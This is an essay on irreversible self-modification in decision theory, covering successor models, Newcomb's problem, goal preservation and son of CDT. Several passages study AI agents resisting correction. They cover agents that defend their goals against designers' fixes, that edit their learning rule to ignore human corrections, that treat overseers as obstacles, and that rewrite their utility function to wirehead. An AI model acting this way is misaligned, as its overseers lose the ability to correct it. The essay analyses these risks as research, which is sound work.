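# Irreversible Self-Modification: Branching Commitments and How a Decision Theory Could Handle Them

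## Agents that choose what they will become

Self-modification is an act that changes the policy, goals, beliefs or decision procedure governing an agent's later acts. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a program. A person self-modifies by taking a drug that permanently dulls ambition, and a program does so by rewriting its own code. The successor is the agent that exists afterwards and makes the later choices. A self-modification is irreversible when the successor cannot undo it or will not want to. For example, a person who has lost their ambition might have an antidote but never see a reason to take it.

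Irreversible self-modification is a subject in decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices ought to follow from its beliefs and values. Decision theorists normally take the agent's goals and probabilities as given and ask which act is best. An agent that can modify itself also has to choose what kind of agent to become.

### Expected utility and decision trees

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of how good its possible outcomes are, with their probabilities as the weights:

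EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, and U is the utility of doing A in that state. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with the usual way of measuring utility, which is to ask what gamble the agent would accept in exchange for an outcome. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 10, an outcome has utility 5 when the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a fair coin for the best or the worst.

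A prospector owns a mining claim. Selling it today is worth 5. The prospector can instead survey it, which will reveal a rich seam with probability 0.6 or a poor one with probability 0.4, and then choose whether to mine or sell. If the seam is rich, mining is worth 10 and selling is worth 4, since half the season has gone. If the seam is poor, mining is worth 0 and selling is worth 3.

A decision tree is a drawing of such a problem. It has choice points, where the agent picks a branch, chance points, where the world does, and outcomes at the tips. This tree starts with a choice point (sell or survey). A chance point follows the survey, and each of its two results leads to a further choice point. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might face. The prospector has five worth distinguishing:

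| First step | If the seam is rich | If the seam is poor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell today | – | – | 5 |
| Survey | Mine | Mine | 6 |
| Survey | Mine | Sell | 7.2 |
| Survey | Sell | Sell | 3.6 |
| Survey | Sell | Mine | 2.4 |

The best policy is to survey, then mine if the seam is rich and sell if it is poor, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. Working backwards from the tips of the decision tree gives the same answer. Mining is better at the rich seam and selling is better at the poor one, so the survey is worth 7.2, which is more than selling today would bring. The two methods agree here because the prospector who decides later has the same preferences as the one who decides now, and because nobody else has acted on a forecast of the decision.

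### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Now suppose the prospector will be homesick by the end of the survey and will want to sell no matter how good the seam is. The prospector knows this today and, by today's preferences, considers selling regardless of the seam's quality a mistake.

A naive agent follows the plan that looks best now and re-plans later. The naive prospector sets off meaning to mine a rich seam, but gets homesick and sells. That course is worth 3.6 by today's utilities, less than the 5 from selling immediately. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. The sophisticated prospector sees that a survey will end in a sale either way, so sells today. A resolute agent carries out its original plan. The resolute prospector surveys, mines the rich seam even if homesick, and gets the full 7.2.

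The usual illustration is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A naive Ulysses sails past unbound and never reaches Ithaca, while a sophisticated one accepts the humiliation of having his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry favours sophisticated choice and argues that resolute choice is hard to make sense of. If an agent cares about honouring plans, the utilities of the outcomes should include that concern. If it does not care, it is hard to see what it would mean to choose against its own all-things-considered preference. If the later self is not free to depart from the plan, it has no choice to make. The entry also holds that Ulysses does not meet the conditions under which resolute and sophisticated choice differ, because the song changes his attitudes. The same doubt may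 apply to a homesick prospector.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that rationality should be judged by the procedure an agent uses to deliberate. The best procedure may require some acts that, considered individually, serve the agent's concerns less well than the alternatives would.

Whoever is right, the sophisticated prospector who sells today gets 2.2 less than the best policy would give, only because the prospector cannot rely on the later self to mine the rich seam. Any method of making the later self mine it would be worth using if it reduced the payoff by less than 2.2, and self-modification is one such method.

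### The successor model

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, gave this idea a formal shape. In the ordinary model of an agent, time runs in steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and a policy takes the whole history so far and yields the next action. Everitt and colleagues make each action a pair:

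action = (act in the world, policy that runs next)

The policy named in the pair selects the next pair, which in turn names a policy, and so on. A policy that always names itself is non-modifying, and an agent that starts with one is an ordinary agent. The homesick prospector's remedy is the pair (survey, "mine if rich, sell if poor"), provided that the second policy keeps naming itself. The agent picks policies by name, for instance by the text of a program, and there are always more policies than names, so there are some policies it cannot pick.

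In this model, self-modification includes accidents, such as Everitt and colleagues' example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. It also includes the rewrites of a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. It excludes learning, because although a program with a fixed learning rule behaves differently as it gains experience, a single policy, from histories to actions, covers all of that behaviour. A change of goals is modelled similarly, with the next utility function as the second member of the pair, and the successor acts on whatever policy is best by that function.

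Forecasting matters here, as it did for the prospector. Everitt and colleagues call an agent ignorant if it predicts the future as though its present policy will keep running, even after it has installed a different one. Much like a naive chooser, such an agent is indifferent between a harmless rewrite and a ruinous one, because neither changes its forecast. A realistic agent predicts what its successor will do and judges the result by its present goals, which gives it a reason to preserve those goals.

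Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates its abilities. They also assume that the agent is clearly separate from its environment, and that modifications affect the environment only through the agent's actions. This last assumption is a serious restriction, because it excludes anyone who can inspect an agent's policy and act on what they find.

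### Plans, promises and other agents

Three familiar activities resemble choosing a successor, and planning is the mildest. A plan does not change the policy that will make the later choice, and that policy may drop the plan. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, shows how little a plan alone can sometimes do. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would receive the money before the time came to drink, so by the afternoon you would have no reason to drink. Because you foresee this, you will find it hard to form the intention. Kavka forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant it. Hypnosis would be a self-modification, and allowing it would remove the puzzle.

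A promise changes the payoffs of a later choice. The same entry describes a worker who never manages to save for retirement and who hates breaking promises. She promises a friend that she will save a share of her pay. She can still spend the money later, but only by breaking her promise. Ulysses' ropes remove the option of giving in. They are a commitment in the strict sense, a step that fixes a later action whatever the agent would then prefer. They do not change his preference, so he strains against them until the song ends. A self-modification can change the preference itself, and then the agent no longer wants to resist.

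Building another agent, like self-modification, means selecting a policy that will run in the future. However, the builder keeps the old policy and can supervise the new agent, argue with it or try to switch it off. After a self-modification, no agent with the old policy remains to object. The two cases can overlap, as Tětek and colleagues count influencing the development of a future AI as one indirect way an AI system might alter its own implementation.

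### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The prospector's mountain is the same whatever the prospector is like, but other people may respond to an agent's dispositions. The standard example of a world that responds to them is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with specific amounts. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor, another agent that forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast, has already put $1,000,000 in B if it predicted that the agent would leave A behind, and nothing otherwise. Its forecasts are correct 99% of the time. For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

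Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the formula above, "P(S if A)" then means the probability that S would hold if the agent did A. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change whether box B is full. Let q be the probability that B is full. Taking only B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. An agent following CDT therefore takes both boxes, and usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of CDT accept this result and reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

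Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent does it. In EDT, "P(S if A)" is an ordinary conditional probability. If the agent takes only B, the box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the agent takes both, B is full with probability 0.01 and the expected payoff is $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only B.

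An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on the policy that was best according to its prior, even after learning more. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before taking its observations into account. Dai (2009) first stated the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asking what a program should return on a given input if it could consider the consequences of its own code returning one thing and not another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, summarizes the later version, in which the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best one, and uses it to look up the answer when an input arrives. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, and UDT agrees with EDT. They disagree if box B is transparent and the predictor fills it only if it foresees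 that the agent, on seeing B full, will still leave A behind. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about what B contains. A UDT agent leaves A behind because, according to the prior, the policy of doing so was worth about $990,000 and the policy of taking both about $11,000.

*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* (2026), a forum post that maps how decision theories fit together, distinguishes UDT from resolute choice, which it can resemble. A resolute agent follows through on a plan it made earlier, while still updating its beliefs. Updatelessness concerns the standpoint from which an agent selects its policy, and the agent need not have ever made a plan.

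In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent offered a binding arrangement to take only box B before the prediction would eagerly accept, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, because at that time the arrangement causes the box to be full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* similarly concedes on CDT's behalf that cultivating a disposition to take one box can be rational even if taking one box is not. So an agent that follows CDT and can rewrite itself has a reason to install a successor that will, in this problem at least, not do what CDT recommends. Once the prediction has been made, the only effect of the same rewrite would be to cost the agent $1,000. The successor model, as Everitt and colleagues set it up, also doesn't cover this case, because the predictor responds to the policy itself.

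The successor model lets us state the problem of irreversible self-modification exactly. Before an agent modifies itself, every policy with a name is a branch it could take. Once a policy π is running, only some policies can still run later. Let R(π) be the set of all policies that could still run, given every possible sequence of future observations. For a non-modifying policy, R(π) contains only π. Do self-modifications generally shrink this set, and do different ones lead to sets with no policies in common, so that the agent can't go back and take another branch? If so, what rule should it use to choose among the branches, given that it can also change the rule?

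## When a change to oneself cannot be undone

The set R(π) contains the policies that can still run once π is running, but it doesn't show why the others can't. Suppose the prospector takes a pill that permanently ends homesickness, stays to work the mine, and ten years later has never gone home. By the standards the prospector held before the pill, taking it was a bad choice. Four different obstacles could prevent the prospector from reversing the change.

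### Four obstacles to going back

The obstacle to undoing a change may be physical. There may be no antidote, or a program may have overwritten its old code without keeping a copy. Planning ahead can often remove this obstacle. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present-day values could become permanent, describes a hypothetical government that has an AI enforce its constitution. The government stores copies of the AI in several places and reloads the original to check that later versions still hold to the original's goals.

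Suppose instead that the prospector carries an antidote but never takes it. The prospector remembers missing home and knows exactly what the pill did, but thinks of it as a cure. Here the obstacle is motivational, because the successor could go back but does not want to. Forethought treats cases like this, where those in power could change their views and their society but won't, as central to the idea of "lock-in".

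A different pill might leave the prospector's feelings alone but plant a false memory that the family has moved away. This prospector would hurry home on learning the truth but has no reason to look for it. The obstacle is epistemic when the successor can no longer see that it erred. Forethought's example is a zealot who chooses to become so certain of a religion that no new evidence could rationally change the belief. Machines can have false memories too. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's finding that if an agent's environment can alter its memory, the agent cannot always be certain whether it has done so. He suggests keeping a small secure memory, with codes for checking the rest.

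A successor may also receive the correction and fail to learn from it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a program that learns from two signals, its task reward and corrections from people. It edits its own learning rule until the weight on corrections is close to zero. The program still looks competent and runs its updates, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the usual picture of an agent that does not want correction. They offer this failure as a hypothesis, supported by learning theory and a small synthetic study, and do not claim to have observed it in deployed systems.

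The last obstacle is strategic, because other agents have already responded to the change. A neighbour who meant to buy the claim hears that the prospector will now never leave, and buys land in another valley. The antidote would bring back the prospector's homesickness, but the neighbour would already have bought land elsewhere. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, since an agent that changes its disposition after the prediction cannot change what the predictor put in the box.

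One way to tell the four obstacles apart is to offer the successor an antidote with a full and truthful explanation. If no antidote exists, the obstacle is physical. If the successor understands the explanation and declines, the obstacle is motivational. If it lacked only the explanation, or cannot understand it, the obstacle is epistemic. If it takes the antidote and becomes just what it was, but is still worse off because of what others did in the meantime, the obstacle is strategic. R(π) is too coarse to make these distinctions. It excludes policies the successor will never choose along with those it cannot choose, and it does not capture the strategic obstacle, because the old policy can run again.

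### Gandhi and the pill

Three of these obstacles also arise with ordinary acts. A town that floods a valley cannot get the valley back, a historian who burns an archive can no longer check a history against it, and a country that breaks a treaty may find that its former allies have made other agreements. In each case, those who acted can still regret it, and regret leads people to rebuild, investigate or apologise.

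The motivational obstacle is peculiar to self-modification, which can remove a value along with any regret at losing it. Often only the modified agent can reverse the change, and it decides by the standards the change gave it. Sometimes others can intervene, as when a doctor gives the prospector the antidote by force or a programmer restores a program from a backup. The obstacle can therefore make a change irreversible only for agents that have no such guardian or have outgrown the one they had. Becoming a parent or joining a religious order is also a self-modification in this sense, since people who do so often come to value different things.

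The standard illustration is a thought experiment about Gandhi, told in *preference stability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. He knows what it does, so he expects that he would murder people after taking it. He regards that as bad, so he refuses.

Gandhi refuses the pill because he predicts what it would lead to and judges that to be bad, not because he dislikes change in general. The LessWrong contributor erratio asked what could persuade him to take it, for instance if he were the only person who could stop a researcher from completing a dangerous AI. By the same reasoning, he would take the pill if he wanted as few murders as possible and it would prevent more than it caused, but he would still refuse if he wanted never to be a murderer himself.

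Suppose that someone slips the pill into his tea and he is then offered the antidote. He predicts that if he took it, he would stop wanting to kill and would kill fewer people, which is bad by his new standards. So he refuses the antidote for the same reason he refused the pill. An agent that protects its goals protects whichever goals it currently has, so a change of goals is very hard to reverse.

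A property is reflectively stable when agents that have it approve only successors that also have it. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the wish for paperclips as an example, since an agent that wants only paperclips will build only other agents that want them. A satisficer, which accepts any option with high enough expected utility, would approve another satisficer, but it might equally approve an agent that maximises expected utility, whose results would also be good enough. The maximiser would normally refuse to turn back into a satisficer, because it would expect to do worse. A motivational obstacle to reversing the change can therefore arise without a trick or a mistake when an agent moves from an unstable design to a stable one. The definition does not limit how many designs can be stable.

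### Three ways to value a change of goals

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument about Gandhi into theorems and found that the argument depends on how the agent computes the value of its future. In their model, a utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores after multiplying each by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, once for every step that came before it. Here u₁ is the agent's present utility function, u₂ is the one it chooses to have next, and h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the histories up to the end of steps 1, 2 and 3.

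A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then:

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both score every step with the present one:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The last two differ only in their forecasts, since the ignorant agent overlooks that its successor will choose the later acts.

Everitt and colleagues describe a program whose task is to win at chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To compare how each agent evaluates this command, suppose each step is one game, γ is 0.9, and a win scores 1 and anything else 0. The program wins 60% of its games when it tries to, and 5% when it has no preference among moves.

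| Agent | Value it computes for keeping its goal | Value it computes for the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps its goal |

Keeping the goal is worth 0.6 a game, for a discounted total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent expects the command to give it a score of 1 at every step, whatever happens on the board, so it values the command at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent predicts that it will play as well as before, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic agent predicts one more serious game, worth 0.6, and then a successor that wins 5% of the time, worth 0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.45. The total, 1.05, is the command's actual value measured by chess wins, whichever agent types it.

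The theorems generalise the three rows. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, even if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will act. In the worst case, the resulting agent cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, though it might instead be indifferent to being switched off. An ignorant agent's optimal policy may include a disastrous modification.

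According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal, every later policy that actually runs will choose acts as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than the current policy after some observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so this would lower the expected value. The successor could not make up the loss after other observations, because an optimal policy already does as well as possible there. An optimal agent will therefore name the current policy over that successor. The same argument applies at every later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as making the program faster without changing its moves. A later policy may also contain bad instructions for situations that will never arise.

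This result assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, that nobody else can alter it, and that it knows what each modification would do. The LessWrong entry on Gandhi points out that less advanced agents might not understand which changes lead to which outcomes. The result also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities are "modification-independent", so that what it expects to observe depends on what it has done in the world and never on which policies or goals it has installed.

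These assumptions also remove three of the four obstacles. There is no physical obstacle because the agent can make any modification at any time, so it can always reinstall an old policy that has a name. There is no epistemic obstacle because it can change its policy or its goals but not its beliefs. Modification-independence removes the strategic obstacle, since the environment cannot react to how the agent has changed. Only the motivational obstacle remains, and the theorem about realistic agents explains why an agent that can always go back would not do so after its goals change.

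### Hibbard's result

Everitt and colleagues were improving on an earlier theorem. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had proved that an optimal agent will not choose to modify itself. Hibbard's agent also chooses an act and a next policy together, taking the pair with the highest value. For another policy to be strictly better to hand over to, it would have to choose a better pair than the agent's own policy would after some observation. This is impossible because the agent's own policy, by definition, chooses the best pair after every observation.

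Hibbard assumed that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defended the second assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues object that the result depends too heavily on this assumption. An ignorant chess program, which values both options at 6, would also keep its goal under this rule, but only because the rule breaks the tie. They showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids any self-modification that matters, while Hibbard had shown only that one optimal policy leaves itself alone.

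In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard restates the theorem with a further condition, that the agent has enough computing power to calculate all these values exactly. The theorem is therefore about an agent that has nothing to gain from changing how it thinks. An agent with limited resources has to approximate the values, and could improve its approximations by acquiring more resources. But it cannot work out in advance what it would conclude with those extra resources. Hibbard proposes that it learn a model of itself, as it does of its environment, and use that model to estimate how much an improvement would help.

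### Keeping a goal and having the right one

These theorems show that a certain kind of agent keeps its goal, but not that the goal was worth keeping, and they apply equally to Gandhi before and after the pill. Everitt and colleagues measure how well an agent does by its original utility function, and say this tacitly assumes that the function captures what people want from the agent. If it does not, the theorem is a reason for concern, since the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent that should refine its goals as it learns about human values would rather modify itself to stop learning. Similarly, an agent designed to try unpromising acts occasionally, in case its picture of the world is wrong, may remove that habit because each trial lowers its expected utility.

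*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the warning to the people who set and enforce the goal. If they keep the agent from getting what it wants, it has a reason to treat them like any other obstacle. This is not true of every goal, however. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for turning a goal of a certain basic kind into one that leads the agent to accept updates. A designer can therefore choose whether an agent will defend its goal, but must choose before the agent is running.

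Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent is means-irrational, they argue, only if it neglects a goal that it has. The agent pursues the goal while it has it and has no obligation to pursue it after dropping it, so there is no time at which the agent is irrational. In a forum comment, *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, one of the three grants that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but the argument is only that dropping the goal is not irrational.

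A critic in the LessWrong thread *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue then and pressing the button is a necessary means to that end.

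The critic seems to me right about Marian, and about Gandhi. Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on caring about its colour. The realistic value function describes goals like hers, because it applies u₁ to every later step, including steps at which the agent no longer has u₁. But some goals matter to an agent only for as long as the agent has them. Someone who plans to eat cake tomorrow because they expect to want it loses nothing if the craving has gone by morning. Southan and colleagues are correct that means-rationality alone does not settle which kind of goal an agent has. The theorems don't settle it either, because they assume goals like Marian's.

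### The cost of return

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, allows for losses that people can do something about, but not enough, which suggests that irreversibility is a matter of degree. If a change were irreversible only when nothing could ever undo it, the word might not apply to any change. Given enough time, a programmer could reconstruct the lost code from records of what it did, a chemist could develop an antidote, and a friend might talk the murderous Gandhi out of killing. Sunstein also observes, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction.

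The natural way to measure how permanent a change is is by what it would take to restore the old policy and a situation as good as the old one, judged by the agent's standards before the change. A change is nearly reversible if the antidote costs a day's wages and nearly permanent if it costs a lifetime's savings. The strategic obstacle can be measured the same way, since the prospector might still win the buyer back by accepting a lower price.

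The motivational obstacle is harder to fit in, because an agent may never return to its earlier state even when returning is easy. Two measures from research on planning and machine learning differ on this point. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action strongly reversible if, for each state in which it might be taken, some policy is sure to lead back to that state from every outcome. By that definition, taking a pill with a reliable antidote is reversible even if nobody will ever take the antidote. *Learning to Undo* (2025) instead assigns each action the probability that the agent will be back in its earlier state within a fixed number of steps, which the learning program estimates from how often it actually returns. For the prospector with the antidote in the saddlebag, that probability is close to 0.

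An agent deciding whether to change itself needs both the price of going back and the chance that anyone will pay it. Let L be the loss, by the agent's present standards, if a bad change stands. Let c be the cost of reversing it, and r the probability that someone able to reverse it will do so. If the reversal leaves no other loss, the expected loss from a bad change is

r × c + (1 − r) × L

When L = 100 and c = 5, the expected loss is 14.5 if the successor will probably notice the mistake and want to correct it, so that r is 0.9. If the change also removes the wish to correct it and r falls to 0.01, the expected loss is 99.05, barely below the 100 expected without an antidote. Reducing c to 0 would lower it only to 99.

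Raising r can help. An agent might arrange beforehand for someone else to hold the antidote and have the authority to use it, or for its successor to be offered something it will value in exchange for taking it. A prospector who no longer misses home might still take the antidote in exchange for a good mule. The murderous Gandhi would also accept some deal, but if killing is all he cares about, he would have to expect it to lead to more killings than refusing would, and the earlier Gandhi would never have agreed to that.

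## Whether the possible changes branch

An agent whose goals change will usually defend the new ones, as Gandhi would after the pill. Whether self-modifications branch depends on how many designs an agent can settle into like this, and on what decides which one it reaches. The case for branching is an argument in four steps:

1. There are several designs whose agents approve only successors of the same design.
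2. An agent that adopts one of these designs will not move to another.
3. An agent's early changes, or the circumstances in which it makes them, decide which of these designs it reaches.
4. So early changes select among lasting branches.

If the first two steps are right, and policies π and π′ have different designs of this kind, then R(π) and R(π′) share no policies.

### Traits that survive self-improvement

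Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a trait of this kind a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, in the Arbital article *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Such a trait has several possible settings, and an agent with any one of them wants to keep that setting, other things being equal. Goals are the standard example. Yudkowsky contrasts them with faults that a self-improving program would probably fix unprompted, such as misunderstanding general relativity, losing to people at poker or crashing on a picture of a dolphin. These faults get in the way of almost any goal, so the program has a reason to remove them. A program that wants paperclips has no similar reason to remove that goal, because wanting paperclips does not get in the way of making them.

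Priors behave like goals in this respect. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, uses a bet on a tennis match. Someone will offer you a ticket that pays £10 if a player called Paolini wins. You don't yet know the price, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10, and you must leave the decision to someone else, who will buy if the ticket seems worth its price. Let p be your probability that Paolini wins and q the other person's. They will buy at any price below £10q, so the profit you expect, in pounds, is

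10pq − 5q²

The expected payoff is highest when q = p. If your probability is 1/3, you expect £0.56 from a chooser who agrees with you and £0.42 from one whose probability is 1/2. Someone whose probability is 1/2 expects £1.25 from a chooser who agrees with them and £1.11 from one whose probability is 1/3. Each of you therefore expects to lose £0.14 by letting the other choose. Pettigrew's general result for this bet is that an expected utility maximiser is content to delegate only to maximisers with the same probability.

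The agent will also accept a successor that has updated the same prior on new evidence, so two people who start with priors of 1/3 and 1/2 may agree after watching Paolini play for a season. Different priors create lasting branches only where the evidence does not settle the matter. Yudkowsky's example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in exchange for your wallet. If your prior gives such promises a tiny probability that is still too large to offset the size of the reward, handing over the wallet has enormous expected utility. Learning more about the world might never correct that prior.

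Yudkowsky's other example is decision theories. UDT and a theory called "son of CDT" both seem to be stable, and they recommend different acts.

### Son of CDT

Son of CDT is the decision procedure that a CDT agent would install in its successor. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* works out what this procedure would be like by considering an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and expects to face Newcomb's problem at 9am.

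Suppose first that the predictor will scan the agent at 8am and base its forecast on the scan. The rewrite then affects what the predictor sees, so the CDT agent installs a successor that takes only box B. It values that successor at $990,000, compared with $11,000 for one that takes both boxes.

Suppose the predictor scanned the agent at 6am. Nothing the agent does at 7am can affect that scan, so according to CDT, a successor that takes only B would give up $1,000 for no gain. The CDT agent therefore wants its successor to take both boxes. The predictor could foresee this from the 6am scan, so it has probably left B empty.

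The predictor knows equally well in both cases what the agent will do at 9am, but the cases differ in whether its forecast depends causally on the rewrite. A predictor that makes its forecast at 8:30 from a 6am scan still falls under the second case.

One successor can handle both kinds of prediction. Where a forecast or a copy of the agent depends on the rewrite, the successor chooses as though its decision also determined the forecast or the copy's action. In all other cases it follows CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any agents it creates will keep 7am as their dividing line, rather than use the time of their own creation. Otherwise, a successor built at noon would take both boxes from a predictor that had scanned its parent at 10am, and would probably find B empty.

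The line falls wherever the agent happened to get its first chance to rewrite itself, which supports the third step of the branching argument. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent has a chance to modify itself at time 1. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy has a chance to modify itself, and at time 4 they play.

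At time 1, before it is copied, a CDT agent reasons that if it becomes a cooperator there will be two cooperators and it will get 2 rather than 1, so it modifies itself. If it misses that chance, then at time 3, after the copying, it reasons that cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, where p is the probability that the other copy cooperates. It therefore stays as it is and gets 1. The agent has the same preferences and decision theory at both times, but whether it becomes a cooperator depends on whether the opportunity comes before or after the copying.

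### Retro-blackmail

Son of CDT does well against every predictor that studies it after the rewrite, but Soares and Fallenstein devised a case, retro-blackmail, in which it loses a lot because of predictions made before the rewrite.

An honest researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original source code and can use it to predict what the program will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays the researcher $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program has a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse to pay.

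| | Virus released | Virus not released |
|---|---|---|
| Program would pay | Program loses $100 million, researcher gains $100 million | No change |
| Program would refuse | Each loses $150 million | No change |

A program following CDT reasons that the researcher's forecast comes from the original code, which it can no longer affect. Let q be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. The program expects to lose q × $100 million if it stays willing to pay and q × $150 million if it installs the refusal. The refusal is never better, so the program doesn't install it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. If the program is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it would pay up to $49 million to keep anyone from installing the refusal in it.

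Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that lets the program reason differently. The researcher is predicting how a program with this source code will decide about the refusal, and so will have predicted whatever the program now concludes. If the program installs the refusal, the researcher will have foreseen it and will leave the virus alone, so the program loses nothing. Their candidate is UDT, though they say that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalise it.

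If the researcher had obtained the code only after the rewrite, the CDT program would have installed the refusal too, because refusing would then have caused the researcher to give up. Son of CDT therefore refuses blackmailers who rely on its new code and pays those who rely on the old code. Later rewrites cannot remove this weakness, because they cannot causally affect the old code either.

An agent of either design would also refuse to switch to the other. When a blackmailer has the old code, a son of CDT calculates that becoming a UDT agent would cost it $50 million if the virus is released. A UDT agent calculates that becoming a son of CDT would cost it $100 million, because the researcher would then release the virus.

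Some defenders of CDT do not regard any of this as a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Burgess and James Joyce accept that an agent should abandon CDT for future dilemmas while keeping it for those already under way. In a passage quoted by Arbital, Joyce explains this attitude using Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were Irene's type, Joyce writes, because she is wishing for the options Irene had, not endorsing Irene's choice. On this view, what to do and what to become are separate questions. Even if Joyce is right, the branches remain, because the argument for branching requires only that the two kinds of agent would not trade places.

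### Whether the branches stay apart

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a sufficiently intelligent agent may keep losing money to blackmailers, because an agent improves itself by the standard it already has. They call this standard its optimization target, which consists of its preferences and its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent paying retro-blackmail understands that agents of another type are richer, but it calculates that becoming one now would only make it poorer. More intelligence would make this calculation more accurate but would not change the result.

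The branches may still lead to much the same behaviour. Son of CDT and UDT agree about every prediction that depends causally on the rewrite. A program might seldom meet a case where the two differ if nobody kept its early code or studied its early behaviour, but it could meet such cases for as long as it runs if its developers published the code. Similarly, evidence makes many priors converge, but not all of them. How much an early change matters therefore depends on the world the agent will live in, as well as on how many stable designs there are.

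The second step of the argument also holds only other things being equal. Arbital imagines a being, Upsilon, that fills box B only for agents that choose whichever option comes first alphabetically. A UDT or CDT agent that learned of Upsilon early enough would have a million-dollar reason to adopt the alphabetical rule. So an agent can leave a stable design if someone rewards it for having another one. What a CDT agent installs also depends on whom it expects to meet, so Son of CDT is less definite than its name suggests. The description of it in terms of 7am assumes that other agents care about what the successor does and not about how it decides.

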